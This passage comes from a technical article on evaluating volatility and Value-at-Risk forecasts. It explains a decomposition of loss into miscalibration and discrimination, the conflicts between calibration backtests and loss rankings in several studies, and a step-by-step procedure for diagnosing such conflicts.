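Dimitriadis and Puke prove that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative if the evaluator fits the regression by minimising the same loss used in the decomposition. A regression line can reproduce the original forecasts (intercept 0, slope 1) or a constant (slope 0), so the fitted line cannot have a higher average loss than either.

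Suppose the true variance is 0.5 on half of all days and 1.5 on the rest. One forecaster always predicts a variance of 1. Another knows which kind of day is coming but, like B, always forecasts a volatility that is 20% too low. Their expected QLIKE losses are as follows.

| | Constant | Informed but too low |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.116 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.144 |
| Uncertainty | 1.000 | 1.000 |
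| Expected loss | 1.000 | 0.972 |

The informed forecaster has the lower loss but, given enough data, fails the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, because the true slope is 1/0.64 = 1.56. With normal returns, its 1% VaR would be exceeded on 3.1% of days, compared with 1.5% for the constant forecast. A supervisor who looked only at calibration would therefore prefer the constant forecast, even though it contains no information about the coming day. The informed forecaster's error is easy to correct by multiplying its variance forecasts by 1.56, which lowers the loss to 0.856, but no rescaling can improve the constant forecast.

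Some researchers recalibrate with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the recalibrated forecast never falls as the original rises. It can detect curved patterns that a straight line misses, but statisticians do not yet know how to base tests on it for time series, and Dimitriadis and Puke argue that it tends to overfit. Their diagnostic plots showed no evidence against a straight line for the forecasts they studied.

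### The best forecasts can fail the calibration test

Dimitriadis and Puke applied the decomposition to the S&P 500 futures forecasts introduced in the first section, which cover 3,617 days from 2008 to 2022. The last column gives the p-value of the Mincer–Zarnowitz test. The losses appear to be scaled up by constant factors, but this does not affect the comparisons.

| Forecast | Loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value |
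|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 0.001 |
| Variance, GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 0.991 |
| 1% VaR, HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| 1% VaR, GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| 1% VaR, historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

For variance, the HAR model has a significantly lower QLIKE loss than GARCH, but the test rejects the HAR model's calibration and not GARCH's. With thousands of observations, a test can detect miscalibration too small to matter. The decomposition attributes only 2% of the HAR model's loss to miscalibration, and the model's advantage over GARCH in discrimination is 23 times as large as that component.

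The 1% VaR rows explain the conflict described in the first section. Only historical simulation passes the calibration test. Its better calibration lowers its loss by 0.193 relative to the HAR model, but its weaker discrimination raises it by 1.288. Recalibration would lower the HAR model's loss to 3.748 and historical simulation's only to 5.037. These reductions are somewhat optimistic because the regression is fitted and scored on the same days.

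#### Testing the parts

Dimitriadis and Puke extend the Diebold-Mariano test to each component to check whether such differences could be due to chance. Miscalibration cannot be negative, so its estimate does not follow a normal distribution when the true value is zero. They therefore reject equal miscalibration only if the two estimates differ significantly and at least one of them differs significantly from zero. The second requirement includes a correction for testing two forecasts. The test of equal discrimination works in the same way.

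This makes the tests conservative. In simulations with 500 observations, they usually rejected true hypotheses no more often than intended, although one test of equal discrimination for the 1% quantile rejected them too often. When two forecasts differed in only one component, the test of that component detected the difference more often than the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test, because the other component no longer added noise.

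In a comparison of two surveys of US inflation expectations over 154 quarters, the squared errors of professional forecasters and consumers did not differ significantly (p = 0.284), but the professionals' discrimination was significantly better (p = 0.037).

For the futures, GARCH's variance forecasts had significantly weaker discrimination than forecasts that use intraday prices. For the 1% VaR, historical simulation had by far the weakest discrimination. The other models had lower losses than historical simulation, and the differences were strongly significant. The HAR and GARCH models did not differ significantly in VaR loss.

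#### The criticism of bank rules

Dimitriadis and Puke conclude that regulation based on backtests can create the wrong incentives, because it may push banks from the HAR forecasts to historical simulation, which reacts slowly to a crisis.

Exceedance rates show how this might happen. Returns fell below the HAR model's 1% VaR on 2.3% of days and below historical simulation's on 1.3%. If exceedances occurred independently at these rates, the HAR model would be in the Basel green zone in about 32% of years and historical simulation in about 77%.

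However, the study's design favours historical simulation on calibration. The study estimated the HAR, GARCH and other parametric models on data from 2000 to 2007 and kept their parameters fixed for the next 14 years, through the financial crisis and the pandemic, while historical simulation used the latest 250 returns every day. A bank that re-estimated its models regularly might see a smaller conflict.

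The conflict also depends on the VaR level. At the 5% level, historical simulation fails the Mincer–Zarnowitz test (p = 0.013), while the four parametric models pass it, with exceedance rates of 5.4% or 5.5%. Historical simulation is then the worst by both loss and calibration. The parametric models' problems at the 1% level therefore come mostly from the normal distribution's far tail, which is too thin.

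### Why calibration tests are still needed

Rejecting the HAR forecasts at the 1% level was correct. Over the whole sample they produced about 83 exceedances instead of the expected 36, and a bank that used them to set its capital would have held too little. Their low average loss shows only that they were better than the alternatives. A calibration test can detect this fault, and the regression used in the test suggests how to correct it.

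Historical simulation also failed two backtests, the dynamic quantile test (p = 0.002) and a one-sided test based on the Basel count (p = 0.024), although it passed Kupiec's test (p = 0.137) and Christoffersen's test of conditional coverage (p = 0.149). So the conflict is partly between backtests, and the result of the dynamic quantile test, which looks for predictable exceedances, agrees with the loss.

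He and Rachev (2026), in *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?*, give a clearer example. They forecast the 2.5% VaR and ES of a portfolio of 60% US shares and 40% long-dated Treasury bonds on 3,772 days from 2011 to 2025. The table shows six of their twelve methods. The joint loss is FZ0, which is negative here because returns are in decimals.

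| Method | Exceedances | Joint loss | Dynamic quantile test, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 2.49% | −3.972 | below 0.001 |
| RiskMetrics-type variance, normal | 3.29% | −4.109 | below 0.001 |
| GARCH, normal | 3.00% | −4.175 | below 0.001 |
| GARCH, t | 2.86% | −4.183 | 0.001 |
| Equal mixture of two correlation estimates, t | 2.84% | −4.197 | 0.074 |
| Exponentially weighted correlations, t | 2.68% | −4.203 | 0.105 |

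Historical simulation has almost exactly the right number of exceedances but the highest joint loss of all twelve methods. The dynamic quantile test supports the loss ranking: at the 5% level it rejects historical simulation and the five other methods with the highest joint loss, and none of the remaining six. This is weaker evidence than twelve separate agreements would be, because several of the methods are variants of one another and all are tested on the same portfolio. But the GARCH models here are re-estimated every month, so stale parameters cannot explain why historical simulation looks better by its exceedance count than by its joint loss.

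The same difference between counts and losses appears in an evaluation of TimesFM, a neural network that Google trained on about 100 billion observations from many kinds of non-financial time series. Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024), in *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, trained it further on returns and tested it on the S&P 100 index and 91 of its constituents, with 2,268 forecasts for each. They compared it with several econometric models, including a generalised autoregressive score (GAS) model that updates VaR using the slope of a joint VaR–ES loss.

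The retrained network had the best ratio of actual to expected exceedances overall, but its quantile loss was only comparable to the GAS model's. Historical simulation's exceedance ratio was closer to 1 than the GAS model's at the 1% level, by 0.076 on average, and it passed Kupiec's test for more assets. At the 5% level, its ratio was 0.030 further from 1 than the GAS model's. As in the futures study, the GAS and GARCH models kept parameters estimated before the evaluation began, while historical simulation used recent data. The network's lead on the exceedance ratio is therefore weak evidence that it forecasts risk better than a regularly updated GAS model would.

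### How often do the losses agree?

Zhao and colleagues report NLL, quantile loss and the joint AL loss for the same six models on eight stock indices, so their results show how often the rankings agree. The table below is calculated from their average losses for January 2020 to May 2026, with VaR and ES at the 2.5% level. A rank correlation of 1 means two losses order the six models identically, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

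| Pair of losses | Indices with the same best model | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NLL and quantile loss | 2 of 8 | 0.21 |
| NLL and joint loss | 1 of 8 | 0.35 |
| Quantile loss and joint loss | 2 of 8 | 0.73 |

The GAS model with a t distribution has the lowest value of all three losses for Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, but no model does so for any other index. If the best model under each loss were chosen at random from the six, any two losses would agree on about 1.3 of the eight indices, so the actual agreement is hardly better than chance. The two tail losses rank all six models similarly, as expected given that the joint loss contains the quantile loss, but the NLL ranking is quite different.

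Some of this disagreement is noise. For Britain's FTSE index, the six models' average quantile losses range only from 0.0731 to 0.0742, so having the lowest loss is weak evidence that a model is better.

The disagreement between NLL and the joint loss is harder to dismiss. The neural model described earlier has the best joint loss for six indices but does badly on NLL. Its estimated density for the FTSE has too sharp a peak near zero and tails that fall off slowly. The two losses have different targets, and more data would not remove the disagreement.

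The conflict was even more uniform in the first half of 2020. The same model had the lowest joint loss on all eight indices, while a version that went on to fit the density and the volatility together had the lowest NLL on all eight. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because each index has only 119 to 126 forecasts for that period and all of them fell in the same crash, so the eight results are far from independent.

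Rankings can be unstable even under a single criterion. In one of Liu and Luger's rankings of 28 models, a model that places fourth for the S&P 500 places nineteenth for the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Both indices track large US companies and usually move together, so noise is a more likely cause than a real difference between the markets. If two losses rank models differently on one index, an evaluator should first check how much each loss's ranking changes on a similar index.

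### Diagnosing a conflict

An evaluator can work through the possible causes in this order, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. **Check the numbers.** Make sure that every criterion uses the same days and units, and compare each average loss with the level expected for that volatility. Then halve every VaR forecast and score it again. If the halved forecasts win by a wide margin, the weights or signs are probably wrong.
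2. **Check the targets.** Simulate returns from a known distribution and score the true forecast against some wrong ones. If a wrong forecast wins in a very long simulation, the criterion has a different target and should not count as evidence about accuracy.
3. **Check for noise.** Test each loss difference, and repeat the comparison without the few most influential days. If only one of two conflicting differences is significant, the data do not establish a conflict.
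4. **Exchange the parts.** Combine each model's volatility forecasts with the other model's distribution and score all four combinations. This shows whether the conflict comes from the volatility or from the shape of the tail.
5. **Split the losses.** If a forecast has the lowest loss but fails a calibration test, compare its miscalibration with its advantage in discrimination. Recalibrate it on earlier data, then score and backtest it on later days.
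6. **Locate the remaining difference.** If two consistent losses for the same quantity still disagree significantly, compare the forecasts threshold by threshold with the elementary scores described earlier. One forecast may be better far out in the tail and the other nearer the centre, and the choice then depends on which errors cost the user more.

The first three steps do not resolve the conflict between the HAR model and historical simulation. A possible fix, from the fourth step, is to keep the HAR model's volatility forecasts but replace the normal distribution with the distribution of past standardised returns. This method is called filtered historical simulation. In Nolde and Ziegel's NASDAQ comparison, the same change to a GARCH-type model improved both the exceedance rate and the average quantile loss.
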